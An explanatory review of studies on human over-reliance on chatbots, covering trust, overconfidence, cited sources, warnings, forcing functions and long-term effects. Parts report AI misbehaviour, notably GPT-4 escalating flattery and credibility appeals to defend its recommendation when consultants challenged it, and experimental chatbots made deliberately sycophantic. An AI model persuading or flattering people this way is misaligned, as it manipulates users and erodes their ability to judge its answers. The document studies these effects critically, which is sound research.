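AI knowledge may also make people overconfident. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), a study of how well people judge AI-generated videos, participants who reported higher AI literacy judged the videos better. But they overestimated their ability by more than other participants. The same was true of people who used generative AI more often. An overconfident person may be less likely to check a video before sharing it, even if she judges videos better than most people.

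In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people solve 20 problems from a law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. Participants overestimated their scores by about four points, and those with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately.

Part of this pattern may come from the way researchers measure AI literacy. They usually ask people to rate themselves, and someone who generally thinks highly of her own abilities will rate her literacy highly and also expect a high score on the test. She will look both literate and overconfident, even if she knows no more about AI than anyone else. In other studies, self-ratings did not predict who gave in to Fan and colleagues' chatbots, and did not reliably predict how pupils handled the chatbots in Clerc and colleagues' study. A test with right and wrong answers about how language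 models work would be a better measure.

### Experience without feedback

Many people learn about a chatbot by using it, and might hope to discover how far they can trust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that this depends on whether users learn the right answers.

In the third of the four experiments, 420 students first answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability. About half then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot. On the first four, the chatbot argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. The fifth was the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer.

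Among students who were told the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had been right four times talked 67% out of their correct answer to the fifth question, compared with 21% for one that had been wrong four times. Students who got no feedback were no warier of the chatbot that had misled them. It talked 48% out of their correct answer, compared with 38% for the chatbot that had been right, a difference that could be due to chance.

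Jones and colleagues found that people's trust in a chatbot was high from the first conversation, although the researchers had expected people to start out sceptical and gain trust as the chatbot proved itself. Trust fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes, and outside experiments such evidence is often missing. A person who asks a chatbot about a mild symptom, or how to word a difficult email, may never find out whether the advice was good. People could therefore use chatbots daily for years and become skilled at getting answers without learning which ones to doubt.

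### Checking a chatbot by questioning it

A natural way to check an answer is to challenge the chatbot on it. A study of consultants at BCG suggests that this can strengthen the case for a wrong answer. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes how the researchers followed 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output while deciding which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. (Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants in the study as 244, so the 72 may be the ones who tried to check the answers.)

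The researchers analysed 4,339 prompts and found that GPT-4 defended its recommendation more strongly the more the consultants challenged it. It first added statistics and analysis to support its original conclusion. If a consultant kept pressing, its replies included apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but the conclusion stayed the same. After further questions, its replies combined more kinds of appeal, stressing GPT-4's credibility and logic and presenting it and the consultant as partners. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that this unrequested material could overwhelm consultants and lead them to override their own expert judgement.

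These accounts describe what GPT-4 wrote, but they give no figures for how many consultants it persuaded. Defending a correct answer is also reasonable, so the important question for users is whether the chatbot reacts differently when it is wrong.

If 70% of a chatbot's first answers are right and it stands by 90% of its answers when challenged, whether they are right or wrong, an answer it defends still has a 70% chance of being right. The user has learned nothing from challenging it, although she may feel much surer. Questioning the chatbot would be useful if it stood by 90% of its right answers but only 40% of its wrong ones, because an answer it defended would then be right 84% of the time, and one it gave up only 28% of the time. The tendency of newer models to agree with their users doesn't solve the problem, because a chatbot that gives way to every objection is as uninformative as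 one that never does.

Questioning a chatbot may offer some protection, judging by Jones and colleagues' experiments. In the early conversations of the third experiment, when students got no feedback, the chatbot won 81% of disagreements when it argued for the right answer, but still won 48% when it argued for a wrong one. Students who saw only a one-line hint followed right and wrong hints about equally often (25% and 32%), so discussion apparently exposed some of the weak arguments. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5, the chatbot won 78% when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, a smaller gap that could have been due to chance.

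The kind of question probably matters. Clerc and colleagues' pupils asked follow-up questions because the first answer lacked something, and a chatbot can often supply what is missing. Asking "Are you sure?" only gets the chatbot's assurance about its own answer. The researchers in the consultant study recommend checking facts outside the chat. For the clothing brands, a consultant could recalculate the sales figures from the company's data, and GPT-4's eloquence would not affect the result.

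### People who enjoy thinking

Temperament may protect some people better than anything they have learned. Psychologists call a person's enjoyment of effortful thinking "need for cognition." In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people with a higher need for cognition followed the chatbot's wrong answers less often. Jones and colleagues likewise found that such people resisted persuasion best.

In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) found the opposite. They had 770 Italian adults talk to one of four language models once a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or math anxiety. After each conversation, participants rated from 1 to 100 how much it had changed their views. People with a higher need for cognition reported more change, as did those who were more agreeable, extraverted or trusting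 of language models.

Differences between the tasks can explain much of this conflict. A few seconds of thought are enough to reject the tempting wrong answers to Shaw and Nave's puzzles, but people who disliked effort could simply accept the chatbot's answer. Participants in the Italian study could not avoid effort, because they had to write at least 50 words about their position and then complete ten rounds of conversation (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026, *Talk2AI*). The website suggested ways to challenge the model, and a hidden instruction told the model to point out fallacies in the participant's opening message. A person who enjoys thinking may take such criticism seriously and revise her view, which needn't be a mistake.

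The studies also measured different things. Shaw and Nave counted wrong answers, while the Italian participants estimated how much they had changed their own minds. People who reflect on their views may be more likely to notice a change, or more willing to admit it. Participants' conviction in their original arguments stayed fairly stable over the four weeks, and Carrillo and colleagues interpret the reported change as a sense of having been influenced rather than a lasting change of belief. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four conversations, so those who finished may also have been unusual.

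Participants in Jones and colleagues' study also had real conversations, yet those with a high need for cognition tended to be more resistant. The conversation itself is therefore unlikely to have reversed the result. The remaining possible explanations are the lack of a correct answer and the reliance on people's own reports of change. Asking participants for their position on a specific policy before and after each conversation would show whether those who reported the most change had moved the furthest.

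The findings on trust are more consistent. Trust in language models was the strongest predictor of reported opinion change in the Italian study, and people who trusted AI more also followed more of its errors in the experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Beck and colleagues. But the title of Carrillo and colleagues' paper goes too far in claiming that language models can persuade "only" susceptible people. Their best model, which also used details of the conversations, explained about a third of the variation in reported change. It is also unclear whether making people less trusting would protect them. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the history video lowered trust about as much as the tutorial did, yet people who watched it were easier to persuade.

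## Which measures change how people rely on AI day to day?

Making people trust a chatbot less does them little good if they then reject its right answers along with its wrong ones. A good measure makes people accept fewer wrong answers without also making them accept fewer right ones, and an experiment can show this only if it counts both.

### Telling better judgement from blanket distrust

Researchers usually ask people for an answer, show them the AI's answer, and let them change their own. The informative cases are those where either the person or the AI was right, but not both. In 2023 Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates for these cases, which they called relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Simpler names are the adoption rate and the resistance rate:

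adoption rate = (times a person switched to the AI's right answer) / (times she was wrong at first and the AI was right)

resistance rate = (times a person kept her own right answer) / (times she was right at first and the AI was wrong)

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, ten of which used these rates. Another ten used an older measure, which counts over-reliance whenever a person's final answer matches a wrong AI answer, even if she had already given that answer on her own.

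Suppose a person disagrees with a chatbot on 100 questions, and the chatbot is right on 70 of them and she is right on 30. If she follows 80% of the chatbot's right advice (her adoption rate) and rejects 40% of its wrong advice (her resistance rate), she gets 56 + 12 = 68 answers right. Then a warning makes her suspicious of everything the chatbot writes, and she follows both right and wrong advice 30 percentage points less often. Her resistance rate rises to 70%, so she accepts 9 wrong answers instead of 18, and a study that measured only over-reliance would show that the warning had halved it. But her adoption rate falls to 50%, so she gets 35 + 21 = 56 answers right, 12 fewer than before. A measure that raised her resistance rate to 70% without lowering her adoption rate would have given her 77.

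If the chatbot were right on only 30 of the 100 questions, the same warning would help, raising her total from 52 to 64. Researchers often plant errors in half of the advice or more, so suspicion helps more in their experiments than it would with a chatbot that is nearly always right.

### Physicians and cited sources

Many chatbots cite sources, which should help users catch mistakes. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 written questions about skin conditions. They then saw the answer and cited passages from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook before a language model replies. They marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

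The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Overall, their adoption rate was 64.3% and their resistance rate 64.6%, but both depended heavily on what they thought of the citations:

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

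When physicians mistakenly thought a passage supported a wrong answer, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a source can look like proof because it covers the right disease or drug, even if it lacks the evidence needed to answer the question.

The table doesn't prove that convincing citations caused physicians to defer, because Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random, and physicians judged them after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already found the answer persuasive may have read the passage more generously. The resistance rates also come from only 48 decisions, so the true figures could be quite different.

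The physicians also had good reason to pay attention to the citations. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the physicians who rated the question found support for CORA's answer, and on 65.8% when they did not. If anything, physicians trusted CORA too little. The study's counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so physicians would have done better by copying every answer than the 82.6% they achieved. Even among the disagreements where they found no support, CORA was right 50 times and the physician 25 times. By sticking with their own answers, physicians kept 23 right answers but missed 33.

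A physician who copied every answer would have an adoption rate of 100% and a resistance rate of 0%, and would catch none of the machine's mistakes. Whether a few more right answers would be worth that depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which a written test can't measure. Chanda and colleagues recommend that systems show users when a search has found little, and whether a source proves the answer or is only about the same subject.

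### Warnings about particular answers

A warning that appears on every answer doesn't help users identify which answers to doubt. Qazi and colleagues had earlier found that flawed recommendations from ChatGPT lowered the scores of physicians with AI training. They then tested a warning that changes from case to case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from June 2026, 72 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

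One group saw only the recommendations. A second group also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard tests, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families rated each recommendation, and their average rating determined the light's colour. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the first (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

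The traffic light is meant to direct a physician's attention to the cases that most need it. But because half of the recommendations were wrong, general suspicion could also have raised the scores. The scores on the three cases with sound recommendations would help show whether it did, since suspicion should have lowered them. The traffic light is more likely than the test results to have helped, because the test results don't indicate which cases to doubt, but the same physicians saw both.

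This kind of signal takes little effort to use, though someone has to pay for three more models to check each answer. Its main weakness is that different models can make the same mistake. If all three rate a wrong diagnosis as correct, the physician sees a green light, which could mislead her just as a convincing citation could.

### Tools for checking an answer

Users can also check answers if the chatbot makes it easy. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a checking tool offsets the appeal of a conversational chatbot. According to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), 477 people believed they were trying out a new health assistant. Each sent it one prompt from a list and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Some had no way of checking the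 answer, and some saw only a small icon warning that it might be wrong. Others had a button that showed whether evidence supported the answer. Clicking it was optional for some of them and required for the rest before they could continue.

Nearly half of the people with the optional button used it. The icon alone did not make people more sceptical. Trust fell only among those who clicked a button, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims. People found the chatbot more credible when it wrote more conversationally, even when the claim was absurd. Sundar thinks this is because a conversational answer seems tailored to the user's question.

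All of the answers were false, so the experiment could not show whether the tool preserves trust in right answers. People who clicked the optional button may have been more sceptical from the start, although this doesn't apply to the required button. The participants thought they were helping to test a product, so they may have checked more than they would at home. Even so, more than half of those with a choice did not check.

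Optional checking may miss the people who most need it. In a 2026 study by Mert Yazan and colleagues, people continued to over-rely on a chatbot even though they could search the web. Whether they checked its answers depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and less on the answers themselves. People who consulted other AI sources were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search were not. Requiring a check would reach the trusting users too, but it would interrupt everyone at every answer, including the correct ones.

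### Answering first and other forced pauses

A cognitive forcing function is an interruption that makes people think before they can continue, like a pilot's checklist. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs with people receiving AI advice. People had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, wait for the AI's answer, or click to request it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing people the advice and an explanation, but people rated the most effective designs worst. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes this conflict as a central problem in designing such interruptions. The designs also helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking, a group that already resisted wrong answers better in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

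People who answer a question before seeing the AI's answer can compare its reasons with their own. But if the AI then agrees with them, they may stop thinking. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people chose a diagnosis for a set of symptoms, listened to an AI's recommendation and chose again. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. Agreement also made them more confident, which is a problem if the person and the AI are both wrong. A sycophantic model may also agree with an answer because the user typed it into the chat, so it would be safer to write it down elsewhere.

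*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested what three measures add when people already answer before seeing an AI's advice. All 400 participants first answered two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was wrong about half the time, and answered again. Some saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information, some saw coloured highlighting on words the model had generated with lower confidence, and some received the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves.

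In the table, adopting advice about the beans means moving at all towards an estimate that would improve one's own:

| Advice | Logic: adopted | Logic: resisted | Beans: adopted | Beans: resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 91% | 15% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 91% | 22% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 93% | 23% |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 63% | 67% | 43% |

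On the bean task, leaving out the answer led to almost blanket distrust. People followed good advice 24 points less often and bad advice 28 points less often. Relative to the time they took on their first attempt, they also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw it unmodified. Many may have decided that the calculation wasn't worth the effort. The same measure worked better on the logic questions, where people resisted bad advice 19 points more often and followed good advice 8 points less often, though the 8-point drop could be due to chance.

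The disclaimer was the only measure that raised both rates on the logic questions. However, only the change in the ratio combining the two rates was statistically significant, and only barely, and one or two of the 36 comparisons would be expected to reach significance by chance. Participants rated the advice as less helpful with any of the three measures, and none of the measures clearly improved their final answers. Neither Liao and Sundar's warning icon nor DiGiuseppe and Robison's general warning about bias had a detectable effect, which is another reason to doubt that the disclaimer works.

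The effect of a pause also depends on what people have to do during it. Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people use an AI for writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, participants had to identify hidden assumptions in the plan, consider how the result would change if one step were different, or do both. Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding mental effort. Doing both brought no further benefit. Yet participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so their opinions were a poor guide to how well a pause worked, as in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment.

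Designers could also intervene only when people seem to trust the AI too much or too little. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) first tested explanations, giving reasons for the AI's answer when a user's trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. Using both kinds, depending on the user's trust, gave the highest accuracy and the least misplaced reliance. The researchers then tested ten-second pauses, meant to stop users from deciding quickly on trust alone. Users with high trust had to wait after seeing the AI's answer before they could decide. Users with low trust saw the message "The AI is thinking..." before the answer appeared, which was meant to make them take it more seriously. To adapt explanations or pauses this way in ordinary use, a system would have to estimate how much its user trusts it. Unless the AI really is working during the pause, the message is also a small case of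 manipulation, because it deceives the user in order to influence her.

Pauses can also backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026), an analysis of the roles language models play in decisions, cites research in which forcing functions worsened automation bias.

### Showing how sure the AI is

A chatbot that expresses uncertainty about only some of its answers could help people decide which ones to check. This works only if those answers are wrong more often than the rest and people understand what the uncertainty refers to.

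The highlighting that Bo, Wan and Anderson tested probably fails on both counts. It marked words to which GPT-4o had given a low probability while writing. But a word can get a low probability just because a synonym would fit equally well, as with "about" and "roughly", and a wrong number can get a high probability. Participants knew that the colours meant uncertainty, but not how the researchers had measured it. On the logic questions, highlighting made people follow right advice 14 points less often and wrong advice 18 points less often, so it mostly made them warier of the advice in general.

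A single confidence level for the whole answer may be more useful. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several additions to an AI's advice and found that showing a confidence level helped people match their reliance to whether the AI was right. More detailed reasoning made little difference. But Raees and Papangelis list uncertainty displays among the measures that had no effect, although they cite only one study for this. The results may differ because the confidence levels were more accurate in some experiments than in others. Showing a model's confidence could do harm when the model is confident but wrong.

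People's confidence doesn't reliably show whether they were right to follow or reject an AI's advice. On Bo, Wan and Anderson's logic questions, confidence rose more after people made the wrong choice than after they made the right one.

### Chatbots that flatter less

Warnings, checking tools and pauses help only if people respond to them. Developers can also change the model, which could protect people who never check anything.

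Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, had 24 students look for bugs in machine-learning programs with help from two chatbots, one after the other. Both ran on the same model and received a note describing what the student had misunderstood. One had instructions to support the student's mistaken ideas, while the other tended to correct them.

With the flattering chatbot, students spent 47% of their time over-relying on unhelpful advice, compared with 3% with the other. They achieved about 5% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the flattering chatbot and 49% with the other. But they relied on both about equally often. The second chatbot therefore helped by giving better advice, without needing to make the students more suspicious.

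Only 7 of the 24 students noticed that one chatbot was more agreeable or offered fewer alternatives. The students rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and some blamed their poor results on their own questions. People who don't notice flattery can't correct for it, which is a strong reason to deal with it in the model.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much an ordinary chatbot could achieve by flattering less. The notes on students' mistakes came from a model that had been given the solutions, so the second chatbot had more information than it normally would. The researchers had also made the first chatbot unusually agreeable. Correction did not always work. One student rejected a correct explanation and then rated the chatbot unreliable because of it.

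Many users prefer a flattering chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly about a personal matter with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They more often said that their choice was easy to talk to and understood them best, while people who chose the challenging one more often said that it gave the most objective advice. A company that makes its chatbot less flattering may therefore lose users to a competitor. The students' equal ratings suggest that this risk is smaller when people want help with a task than when they want to talk about their lives.

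Developers could also make a chatbot seem less human, as Macrine recommends. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues tested one way to do this by playing half of their recommendations in a human-like voice, with breaths and hesitations, and half in a flat, synthetic one. Participants heard a clear difference, but the voice had no detectable effect on how often they changed their diagnosis. The wording was the same in both voices, and it may matter more than the voice. Liao and Sundar found that a conversational style made false claims more credible, and Yazan and colleagues found that a warm style made people agree more with a chatbot's wrong answers.

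### What lasts beyond the first session

Nearly all of this evidence comes from single sessions. Liao and Sundar's participants sent one prompt; Bo, Wan and Anderson's typically finished in under ten minutes; and the physicians who saw the traffic lights worked on six cases. No published trial seems to have followed people for weeks to see whether case-specific warnings, checking tools, forced pauses or uncertainty displays keep working. The same is true of the statement of purpose that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested and of the reminders in companion apps. Rewards for accuracy can also reduce over-reliance, but *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) leaves open whether that effect lasts.

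Researchers have neglected this question for decision aids in general. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that help people make decisions and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. They define a habituation effect as the difference, at a given time, between the results of people who have had the algorithm's help all along and those of people getting it for the first time.

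The same comparison would work for a warning. Suppose that on their hundredth case, physicians who see a traffic-light warning for the first time score 8 points higher than they would without one, but those who have seen it on every case score only 2 points higher. The habituation effect is then −6 points, and a one-day trial would overstate the long-term benefit by a factor of four. To measure such effects, Wang and Baiocchi recommend giving some people the help and taking it away at different, randomly chosen times, and comparing them with people who always have it and people who never do.

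Warnings are especially likely to lose their effect if the AI is usually right. Suppose a light turns red for 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If half of the answers are wrong, as in Qazi and colleagues' trial, 1,000 answers produce 400 justified red lights and 50 false alarms. If only 2% are wrong, they produce 16 justified red lights and 98 false alarms, and users soon learn that most red lights are false alarms. Bo, Wan and Anderson expect their disclaimer to lose its effect in a similar way, and suggest showing it only when errors are particularly common. But they also cite a study in which a disclaimer reduced students' reliance on wrong guidance in a real classroom.

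The best evidence that a measure can keep working is for reducing flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 Americans talk about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, or use no chatbot. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood than those with the neutral one and more strongly intended to act on its advice, and these effects did not wear off during the study. They were also slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

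A less flattering chatbot can therefore make people less ready to follow its advice for at least three weeks. The trial can't show whether they also became better at recognising bad advice, because personal advice usually has no agreed right answer. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), an overview of long-term research on how people interact with AI, notes that controlled trials typically last only weeks, as this one did, and may make conversations less natural. Field studies are more realistic, but establishing causes in them is harder.

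Measures that help people while they use an AI could also leave them worse off without it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news was true. Their accuracy was 21% higher with an AI's help, but by the fourth week their accuracy without it had fallen by 15.3%. They also agreed with the AI more often over time. People who depend on traffic lights or checking tools might similarly lose practice in judging answers themselves. Researchers would miss this loss if they measured adoption and resistance only while those tools were on.
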